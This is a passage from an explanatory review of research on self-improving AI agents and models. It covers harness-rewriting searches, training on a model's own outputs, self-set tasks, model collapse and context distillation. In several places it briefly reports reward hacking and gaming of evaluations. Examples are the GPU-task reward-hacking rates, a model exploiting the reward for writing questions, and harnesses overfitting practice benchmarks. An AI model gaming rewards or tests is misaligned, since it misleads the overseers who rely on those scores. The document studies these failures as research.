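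The inner agent sees a public score for each solution it tries, then submits one of them. The outer agent judges it by a private score on data the inner agent never saw:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂_t)

Here a is the version of the inner agent, T is the number of tasks, and r_priv(x̂_t) is the private score of the solution submitted for task t. An inner agent that raises its public score by exploiting a flaw in the public test gains nothing unless its private score also rises. The fixed budget also prevents a version from winning by using a larger budget than the others.

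The inner agent started as a pared-down version of Weco's older research agent and used Gemini 3 Flash. In eight days the outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed 99 rewrites. Seven beat every earlier version, and together they raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its staff developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

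The July report compared the agents on three outside benchmarks. The evolved agents beat the production agent on all three, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the report. The September paper used four outside benchmarks, covering algorithm contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting model. The final version matched or exceeded the production agent on each, but an earlier version, from step 47, did better than the final one on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model.

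Although it comes from only one task, the weather result is the most striking because none of the practice tasks involved weather or physics. Both evolved agents found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

On a separate set of graphics-processor programming tasks, reward hacking also fell, from 55% in the starting agent to 32% in the evolved one, compared with 39% in the production agent. Srikanth and colleagues didn't directly select for less reward hacking, though the private scores removed some of the benefit of cheating.

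The result depended more on people than the comparison of eight days with two years suggests. The outer agent that wrote all 99 rewrites was the production agent, so the staff's two years of work also contributed to the winning version. Weco also chose the tasks, the scoring and the starting code. Still, the run shows that an agent can take over much of the trial and error in harness design, including for agents that help develop new models.

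### Putting the improved agent in the improver's role

AIDE² used the same outer agent to make improvements throughout its main run, so the process was repeated improvement by Liu and colleagues' definition. Weco calls it recursive because each accepted rewrite became the code for the next edit.

To test whether self-improvement is recursive, researchers can give the original improver and the improved agent the same starting code, model and budget, then have each produce a series of new versions. If the improved agent's versions do better on held-out tasks, it has become better at making improvements. A rising score in the original run isn't enough to show this, because an improver that never changes can also produce one.

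Weco ran this test, but the result was inconclusive. The search kept finding improvements with an evolved agent in the outer role, but Srikanth and colleagues could not clearly distinguish that agent's performance from the production agent's. Random variation in both loops made the comparison noisy, and more runs would have cost too much. According to Noqta's account of the July report, the agent from step 47 levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final results were not significantly better. It may therefore have reached similar results in fewer steps.

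To test whether the Darwin machine's improved agents also made better edits, Zhang and colleagues ran a second search in which the starting agent wrote every edit. Its early gains were good but soon tapered off, and the search in which agents edited themselves improved more on both benchmarks. This is the best evidence among these systems that a better agent also made better edits. However, the starting agent was deliberately basic and had to view and replace whole files. Switching to an agent with ordinary editing tools might give a one-time boost without making each later generation improve faster than the last.

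Neither SICA's main experiments nor the Huxley machine's include such a control. The Huxley machine's family score mixes the ability to improve with the quality of the code that descendants inherit. A version with a well-written file editor can have successful children even if it is no better than its rivals at choosing what to change. A swap test removes this advantage by starting both improvers from the same code.

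*Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin machine, lets the agent rewrite the instructions and code that govern how it makes changes. An analysis of the agent's edits found that it had learned to track its own performance, diagnose faulty behaviour and keep knowledge for later generations. The paper describes this as improving the ability to improve. These abilities are sensible, but their presence in the code doesn't show how much they helped the next round.

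Each of these systems also has a part that stays fixed. The Darwin machine can't edit its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and AIDE² always keeps the version with the highest private grade. None of them retrains its model, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code. Other researchers have begun to change the harness and weights together.

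### When the harness fits the benchmark

The more versions of a harness a search tests on the same tasks, the more likely it is to find one that suits those tasks in particular. The harness might contain advice that applies only to them, or a version might win by luck and become the parent of all later ones. Lee's team at Google designed RRSI to reduce this overfitting by limiting both the edits a model can propose and the ones the search accepts.

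The first limit caps the number of separate changes in one proposal, and the cap falls as the search goes on. If the maximum is five and the minimum is one, the search allows five changes at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Early proposals can combine several ideas, and the smaller, later ones make it clear which change had which effect. The model also receives a record of every earlier proposal and its result, so that it doesn't keep retrying failed ideas.

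Before any testing, another model call reads the edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. The tested version must then satisfy

score ≥ best score so far − δ

where δ is the amount by which the unchanged harness's score varies between runs. Suppose the best score is 90 and δ is 1. A version that scores 89.1 can pass, but a later one that scores 88.2 can't. If the program compared each version only with the previous one, both would pass, and small losses could add up. Larger gains also justify larger increases in running cost, and the search marks parts of the harness that have stopped helping for deletion.

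Lee's team compared RRSI with four other methods, giving each the same starting harness, model and number of proposals. All five methods revised the harness using tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The last column shows the average score on three other benchmarks of professional tasks: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| Method | Practice tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
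| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its limits | 92.8 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 |

Every method raised the agent's score on the practice tasks, but only RRSI raised its score on outside tasks by more than a point, and two methods lowered it. RRSI gained the least on the practice tasks, so developers who chose a method by its practice score would have ranked it last. Without RRSI's limits, the same search scored 2.3 points higher on the practice tasks and 3.3 points lower on the outside tasks.

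The evolved harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the starting harness and 3.80 million for the version without limits. Some of RRSI's gain over the starting harness may therefore come from the extra computing, but its lead over the version without limits can't, because that version used more tokens.

RRSI's largest gains, 14.1 points on practice tasks and 4.7 points on other tasks, come from different experiments. The 14.1-point gain was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same harness added only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the model already scored 76.8%. The 4.7-point gain was on JobBench, using a harness developed with Claude Opus 4.8 on legal work. So even with RRSI's limits, much of a large gain on practice tasks may not carry over to others. The Terminal-Bench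 harness did raise the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model not used in the search, from 11.2% to 14.6%.

### The ceiling set by a fixed evaluator

A search can also stall without overfitting. If two versions of the database agent both answer all fifty test questions correctly, their scores provide no basis for choosing the better one. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) argues that self-editing agents in general slow or stop improving once they have learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish.

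In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) respond by improving the evaluator along with the agent. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search runs in stages, each with one fixed evaluator so that scores within the stage are comparable. During each stage, the search also develops challenger evaluators and tests them against a separate set of objective or human judgements. At the end of the stage, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on that set. The search then discards the old evaluator's scores, since mixing them with the new ones would compare agents by different standards.

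On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen search used a code reviewer as its evaluator, in addition to the benchmark's own tests. It was compared with a Huxley-style search with a fixed evaluator, and both used GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning per task. The two searches were about equal when the fixed search found its best agent, but only the Red Queen search improved after that. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the fixed search and 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra in a simple harness. When the model was allowed to reason more, the simple harness reached 83.0% and the Red Queen agent 85.7%, which reduced the gap between them from 13.3 points to 2.7.

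The method matters more for work that has no direct test, such as writing a scientific paper. Iacob and colleagues developed a writer and a reviewer together, using real acceptance decisions to check the reviewer. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% of those from a similar-cost search with a fixed evaluator. No people judged these papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the same Red Queen search as the writer. The strictest reviewer accepted only 2% of the Red Queen papers and 1% of the fixed-evaluator papers.

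In mathematical proof writing, the search's best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, while a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the agent averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08. The pipeline earned full marks on 55.0% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the agent.

The evaluator still needs something fixed to improve against, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a set of human judgements may limit how good it can become. They tried to overcome this limit by also rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This corrected a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, while the new reviewer accepted both at similar rates. However, the new reviewer agreed with the real acceptance decisions less often.

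## Training a model on its own outputs

An agent that rewrites its harness still depends on the same model. Retraining changes the model, though the basic loop resembles a harness search. The model makes many attempts at a set of tasks, a verifier checks the attempts, and developers train the model to make the successful ones more likely. They then repeat the process with the new model.

If the new model solves tasks that the old one never did, the next round has new solutions to train on. Otherwise, the model soon has little left to learn from further rounds.

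### Keeping the attempts that pass

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten worked examples in its context, and it wrote reasoning and an answer for every question. They then *fine-tuned* the model (gave it a short period of extra training on chosen text) on the reasoning that led to right answers. The new model attempted all the questions again, and the reasoning behind its right answers became the next training set. Each round of training started from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

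On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples alone. It scored 60.0% after ordinary training on all the correct answers, and 68.8% after training with STaR.

The model stopped improving once it could solve no new training questions, because failed attempts added nothing to the training set. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They removed the hint before training, so the model learned to produce the reasoning without it. Developers can use the same method to train a model to act as if its notes were present. Hints raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger.

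Results on other tasks depended on how much the model could already do. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and almost none on longer sums. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%. Without hints, it learned each length only after it had become good at sums one digit shorter. On GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to only 10.7%. After dozens of rounds, the model solved little more than a quarter of the training problems, and hints barely helped.

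A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. With five options, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and STaR trains on the lucky guesses too. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to collect more successes, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that this problem persists in newer training methods. Rewarding right answers alone doesn't ensure that the written reasoning affects the answer, or that a reader could reach the answer from it.

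The gains shrink from round to round even when people supply reference answers throughout. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trained a model to write spreadsheet formulas, partly using formulas the model had written itself. On a dataset outside its training domain, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed near 69%. The model's own formulas improved as it did, and it could learn less from them as they approached the best it could write.

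### Learning from failed attempts

STaR discards failed attempts unless a hint leads the model to the correct answer. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, by making the actions in them less probable. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, and a verifier gives each attempt a reward R of 1 or 0. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

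Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

A is called the *advantage*. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the model from changing too much at once, training also caps the effect of each update and penalizes the model for moving far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose the database agent makes 16 attempts at a question and 4 succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

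This means the agent needs many attempts to learn from very hard tasks. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of groups provide no signal. The agent would need about 300 attempts per question for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The standard version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Each success then gets +1.73 when there are 4 successes in 16, and +3.87 when there is only one, so rare successes have a stronger effect. The model still learns nothing from a group with no successes.

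Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO saves memory by omitting this model, but usually needs many more attempts per task. In DeepSeek's experiments, GRPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

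### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about what these gains consist of. Training may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell the two apart, they compare the trained model with its *base model*, the version from before reinforcement learning, and give both many attempts. The measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with a chance p of success per attempt,

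pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises its chance to 60% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two. Its pass@1 rises to 48%, but its pass@256 falls to 80% because it can no longer solve two of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved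 in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' late successes. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that the models solved least often. The base model had 25 such problems and had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a guess would rarely pass a full set of tests.

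*Distillation*, in which a model trains on the outputs of another model, produced a different result. A model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from.

The best-known reply came from ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Its researchers argued that base models catch up mainly in subjects where they were already well trained, and that prolonged training can add abilities elsewhere. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on ProRL's models. Four of these researchers had also worked on ProRL.

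The base model and the trained model each had the same number of attempts at each of 3,404 questions, often thousands. Both models solved 2,388 of them at least once. The later ProRL model solved 48 that the base model never did, and failed 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these differences could be chance, since a model that solves a question very rarely may not solve it in a given sample. But all eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained.

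ProRL did have clear successes. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although the base model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even at the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's argument that further training can add more in areas where the base model has had less.

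*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined what reinforcement learning changed in a 4-billion-parameter model. The training had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The researchers let the base model write each solution but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%.

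A few substitutions could still have large effects because the base model continued from each one, and its solutions became almost twice as long. Inserting the base model's own top choice at such positions gave an accuracy of only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the trained model's choices, so what the trained model had learned mattered. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety than the trained model alone. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

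*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to better formatting, but found a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

*Select and Improve* (2026) controlled which reasoning strategies a model had seen before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen only forward or only backward reasoning generalized to somewhat longer problems and then levelled off. A model that had seen both initially chose between them at random, then learned through reinforcement learning which to use. This model did better because it had more strategies to choose from, not because it invented a new one.

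The best argument for new abilities concerns problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can improve individual steps until the model can complete chains of them that it never completed before. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost always fail even if given 256 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes the long task 12% of the time, which is in practice a new ability, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step.

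GPT-J's progress in addition seems to fit this pattern, since each longer sum used a procedure the model had practised on shorter ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the order of tasks central for the same reason. The model never succeeds on the problems that most require new reasoning, so ordinary training gets no signal from them.

The evidence therefore suggests that training a model on its own outputs mainly makes it more reliable, with some new abilities where tasks build on one another. This evidence comes mostly from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies. Greater reliability is valuable to a user who wants one answer and has no verifier, because that user can't benefit from a solution that appears once in 256 attempts. But a self-improving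 loop needs those rare solutions as training material, so a model that stops producing them has less to learn from in later rounds.

### A model that grades its own answers

All of these methods use answers or tests from outside the model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did without these for general instructions, such as requests for advice or an explanation. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote several responses to each instruction and graded them itself. The researchers used the grades to pair better responses with worse ones, then trained the model to favour the better ones.

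They did this three times. The model got better at both following instructions and grading, so each round had a better judge than the last. This is close to recursive improvement as Liu and colleagues define it, because the judge, which is part of the improver, changed along with the model. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. But another language model judges the responses there, so a response could score well because it has traits that language models in general rate highly.

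Self-grading works less well when an answer is either right or wrong. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), existing self-grading methods did poorly on mathematics.

For such questions, researchers often replace the grade with a vote. The model answers several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose the model makes nine independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right, and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. The vote is then right 73% of the time, so it is a better training target than a single attempt. If each attempt has only a 40% chance of being right, the vote is right 27% of the time, and training will usually reinforce the wrong answer.

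A vote also measures only agreement, and a model can achieve perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which large reasoning models, after prolonged training on their own votes, ignored the question and produced one fixed answer.

### A model that sets its own tasks

The model can also supply the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model invents small programming problems and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The system runs the code in a Python interpreter to check that each problem is usable and to find the right answer, so verification still comes from outside the model.

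Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with this label, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. A question on which all ten answers agree earns nothing, because it is too easy. One on which nine agree earns 0.2, and one that splits the Solver evenly earns the full reward of 1. The researchers then freeze the Challenger, collect 8,000 new questions and train the Solver with GRPO on those where three to seven of the ten answers agree.

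After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.1%. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger raised it only to 45.0%, and Absolute Zero raised it to 46.4%. Scores on general reasoning also improved, although all the practice questions were about maths.

The gains then reversed in every model size that Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds.

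Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the run to ten rounds and looked for the cause in *Questioning the Questions*. In their tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.2% before any training, higher than in the original paper. R-Zero's best score was again about 49%, so its gain was 2.9 points instead of 6.5. By the tenth round, the score had fallen to 34.6%, which was 11.6 points lower than before training.

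One cause was invalid questions, which had missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. The Challenger's reward was the same whether a question split the Solver's answers because it was hard or because it had no proper answer. The share of sampled questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% by the fifth. The filter made this worse because it kept the questions that divided the Solver, and only 27.6% of those were valid.

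To measure the damage from broken questions, Li and colleagues trained the same base model once on an original set of 1,273 questions, 507 of which were broken, and once on a version in which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The model scored 46.5% after training on the original set and 49.9% after training on the repaired one.

The Challenger also kept writing the same few types of question. In a sample from the fifth round, three types made up 59.5% of the questions. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so the Challenger could avoid it by changing the names and numbers. The penalty's grouping method split the most common type into 22 groups.

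Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, addresses both problems. Before the loop begins, they train the Solver to reply "invalid" to broken questions. The Challenger loses reward when more than half of the Solver's replies are "invalid". A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them is essentially the same. If a fraction p of the batch has the same structure as a question, that question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

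| Qwen3-4B-Base, 46.2% before training | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best maths score | 49.1%, in round 3 | 51.9%, in round 10 |
| Maths score after ten rounds | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Share of questions in the five commonest types, round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| Correct labels on valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero was training the Solver on labels that were almost always wrong. R-Quest avoided this, but it relied on an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label the examples that taught the Solver to recognise broken questions. Most of R-Quest's gain came in the first five rounds, when its score reached a high of 51.6%. The next five rounds added only 0.3 points.

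Another safeguard for such a loop is to tie it to outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents that write their own questions but get the facts from a search engine. Even then, a model can exploit the reward for writing questions, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this problem.

### A model that writes its own training material

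A model can also decide what to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model reads new information and writes a "self-edit", the material for its next update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains the procedure for a short encyclopedia passage. The model lists implications of the passage, and the researchers fine-tune it on that list. They then test whether it can answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

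An outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the researchers use each one to update a separate copy of the model. They keep the self-edits whose copies do best on the test and train the model to write more like them. This loop is the same as STaR's, except that each attempt is a set of training material and the verifier tests the model trained on it.

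*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language review of self-improvement research, reports that accuracy on the passage questions rose from 32.7% to 47.0% after two rounds of this outer training. The 7-billion-parameter model's self-edits also worked better than training material from the much larger GPT-4.1.

The outer loop's contribution is clearer in a second experiment. A small Llama model had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples, and it wrote self-edits that specified how to expand the examples and which training settings to use. Without any update, it solved none of the test puzzles. With self-edits, it succeeded 20% of the time before the outer-loop training and 72.5% afterwards, though a hand-designed update still did better.

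With SEAL, a model gets better at preparing its own updates, which is one part of how it improves. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* points out that each self-edit moves one passage into the weights without making the model better at absorbing the next. Only the outer loop makes the model better at absorbing new passages, and it depends on test questions with known answers.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each self-edit means training a copy of the model on it and testing the result. Successive updates can damage what the model learned earlier. The Chinese review reports that SEAL's developers recommend keeping facts in an external memory and updating the weights only for experience that should affect behaviour over the long term.

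### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own outputs for many generations can lose variety even if none of those outputs is wrong. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this *model collapse*. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as models gradually losing information about the real data they started from, including how diverse it was.

A bell curve shows how this works. Each round draws 100 random values from the current curve, then fits a new curve using their average and their variance, a measure of how widely they spread. The next round draws only from the new curve. The values in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is, on average, only 99/100 of the variance of the curve they came from. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%.

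A corrected formula for the variance removes this bias on average across runs, but the curve still narrows in most runs because random errors multiply from round to round, and a 20% loss takes a 25% gain to reverse. The centre of the curve also drifts, because each new estimate of it is slightly off and later rounds don't correct the error.

Rare cases disappear first. Something that occurs once in 1,000 outputs is missing from about 90% of samples of 100, and a model trained on one of those samples can't learn it. For a language model, a rare case might be an unusual turn of phrase or an uncommon way to solve a problem.

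*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) kept the real data and added each round's outputs to it, instead of replacing the old data each time. With only this change, collapse no longer occurred. The bell curve behaves the same way. If each new curve is fitted to all the values so far, the expected variance in round k is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²) instead of 0.99. The losses shrink so quickly that their total stays below 2%.

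| Round | Variance left, newest 100 values only | Variance left, all values so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of handling data. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), citing Shumailov and colleagues among others, says that collapse persists across scales and is very sensitive to even small amounts of synthetic data. The bell curve suggests that this depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. Few developers would deliberately discard that data, but a self-training loop can come close to doing so if each round trains only on the newest model's outputs.

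Keeping old data prevents a loss but doesn't improve the model. To improve, the model needs training data with information that its own outputs lack, which a verifier can supply. Suppose the database agent is right 30% of the time. If it trains on everything it produces, about 70% of its examples are wrong. By the same arithmetic as for self-scored memories, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises the share of right examples to 79%. If it accepts both at the same rate, the share stays at 30%, however strict the verifier is. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) similarly concludes that selecting good synthetic data can prevent collapse and that verification makes continued training on it worthwhile.

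However, selection also narrows a model's outputs. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested models that had learned from verified answers, and found that they still lost some of their rarer solutions. A verifier also protects only the abilities it tests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* warns that each round of fine-tuning can overwrite weights that other abilities depend on. The accounts department's figures would show whether the database agent still counts renewals correctly, but not whether it has become worse at explaining them to a customer.

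## Moving experience from context into weights

A note helps an agent only when the harness supplies it, while a model trained on its own unaided outputs mostly becomes more reliable at what it could already do. Several methods combine notes with training by having the model work with helpful text in its context, then training it to act the same way without the text.

### Training a model to do without its notes

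The basic technique is *context distillation*. Suppose the database agent gets the March question with a note that renewals are in the table "subs_v2". When the model, called the *teacher*, chooses a table, it gives "subs_v2" a probability of 90%, "subscriptions" 2% and all other names 8%. A copy of the model, the *student*, gets the same question without the note and gives them 5%, 80% and 15%. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, here and at every other point in the answer. Once the student has trained on enough questions like this, the harness can leave the note out.

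Training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)]

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. In the example, the divergence starts at 2.48, falls to 0.05 if the student's probabilities move to 80%, 8% and 12%, and reaches 0 when they match the teacher's. The teacher provides a target for every token, whereas a verifier only judges the whole attempt. But the student also learns any errors in the teacher's notes, such as the wrong table name.

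If the teacher writes the text on which the two models are compared, the student may practise on situations it would never reach by itself. In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* to train models on lessons drawn from their past solutions. They report higher accuracy than their baselines on mathematics and text games, with less damage to other abilities.

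### A teacher with the feedback in its context

The helpful text can also be feedback on the student's latest attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses this approach in a method called SDPO. The model makes several attempts at a problem. For a failed attempt, the feedback may be an error message, a successful attempt from the same group, or both. The same model then receives the problem with the feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt. This step adds little time because the model doesn't write a new answer.

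The change in probability becomes the token's advantage, the quantity that GRPO calculates from rewards:

A(v) = ln[π(v | x, f, y) / π(v | x, y)]

Here v is a possible next token, x the problem, f the feedback and y the answer up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 60% to 10%, the token's advantage is −1.79. A token whose probability doesn't change gets 0. GRPO would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage, including the ones that were fine.

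Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy on 131 recent programming-contest problems and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. The model trained on the same problems, with half of the final tests, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would solve new problems. On separate test questions in science and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

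SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its lead over GRPO was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues also found that letting the teacher improve along with the student helped only when the teacher changed slowly. The best score was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 50.6% with one that changed slowly. When the teacher always used the student's latest weights, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

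### Slower processes as teachers

Notes, feedback and extra thinking time are all ways to make a model temporarily better than it is alone. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, had a neural network that suggested moves and a search that used the network to look ahead. The search chose better moves than the network by itself. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the process. The rules of Go determined who had won, so the program always had an outside standard.

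Most questions have no such standard. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* for them. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person has better helpers and can take on harder questions. If Amp(M) is the person working with copies of model M, each round trains the next model to imitate it:

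M(k+1) ≈ Amp(M(k))

The model can improve only while the team's answers are better than its own. In iterated amplification, how the person divides questions and combines the answers also defines what counts as a good answer, so the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes in that process.

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program in place of the person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the true answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment didn't test whether people can divide real research questions this neatly.

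### Distilling an agent's past attempts

An agent's records of earlier attempts can serve as the teacher's notes. But having the teacher redo each task would require more experiments or test runs, which may be slow and expensive. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, avoid this by having the teacher revisit the recorded attempts. At each step, the teacher sees a condensed version of the whole record, including what happened later, and decides what it would do next. The student learns to make the same decision without the condensed record. The next step continues from what actually happened, so nobody has to run the teacher's choice.

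Gou and colleagues tested this on 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games, using unnamed in-house models. The agent first tried each task several times.

| Method | Software tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the raw records | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Distillation from the records | 51.4% | 43.8 |
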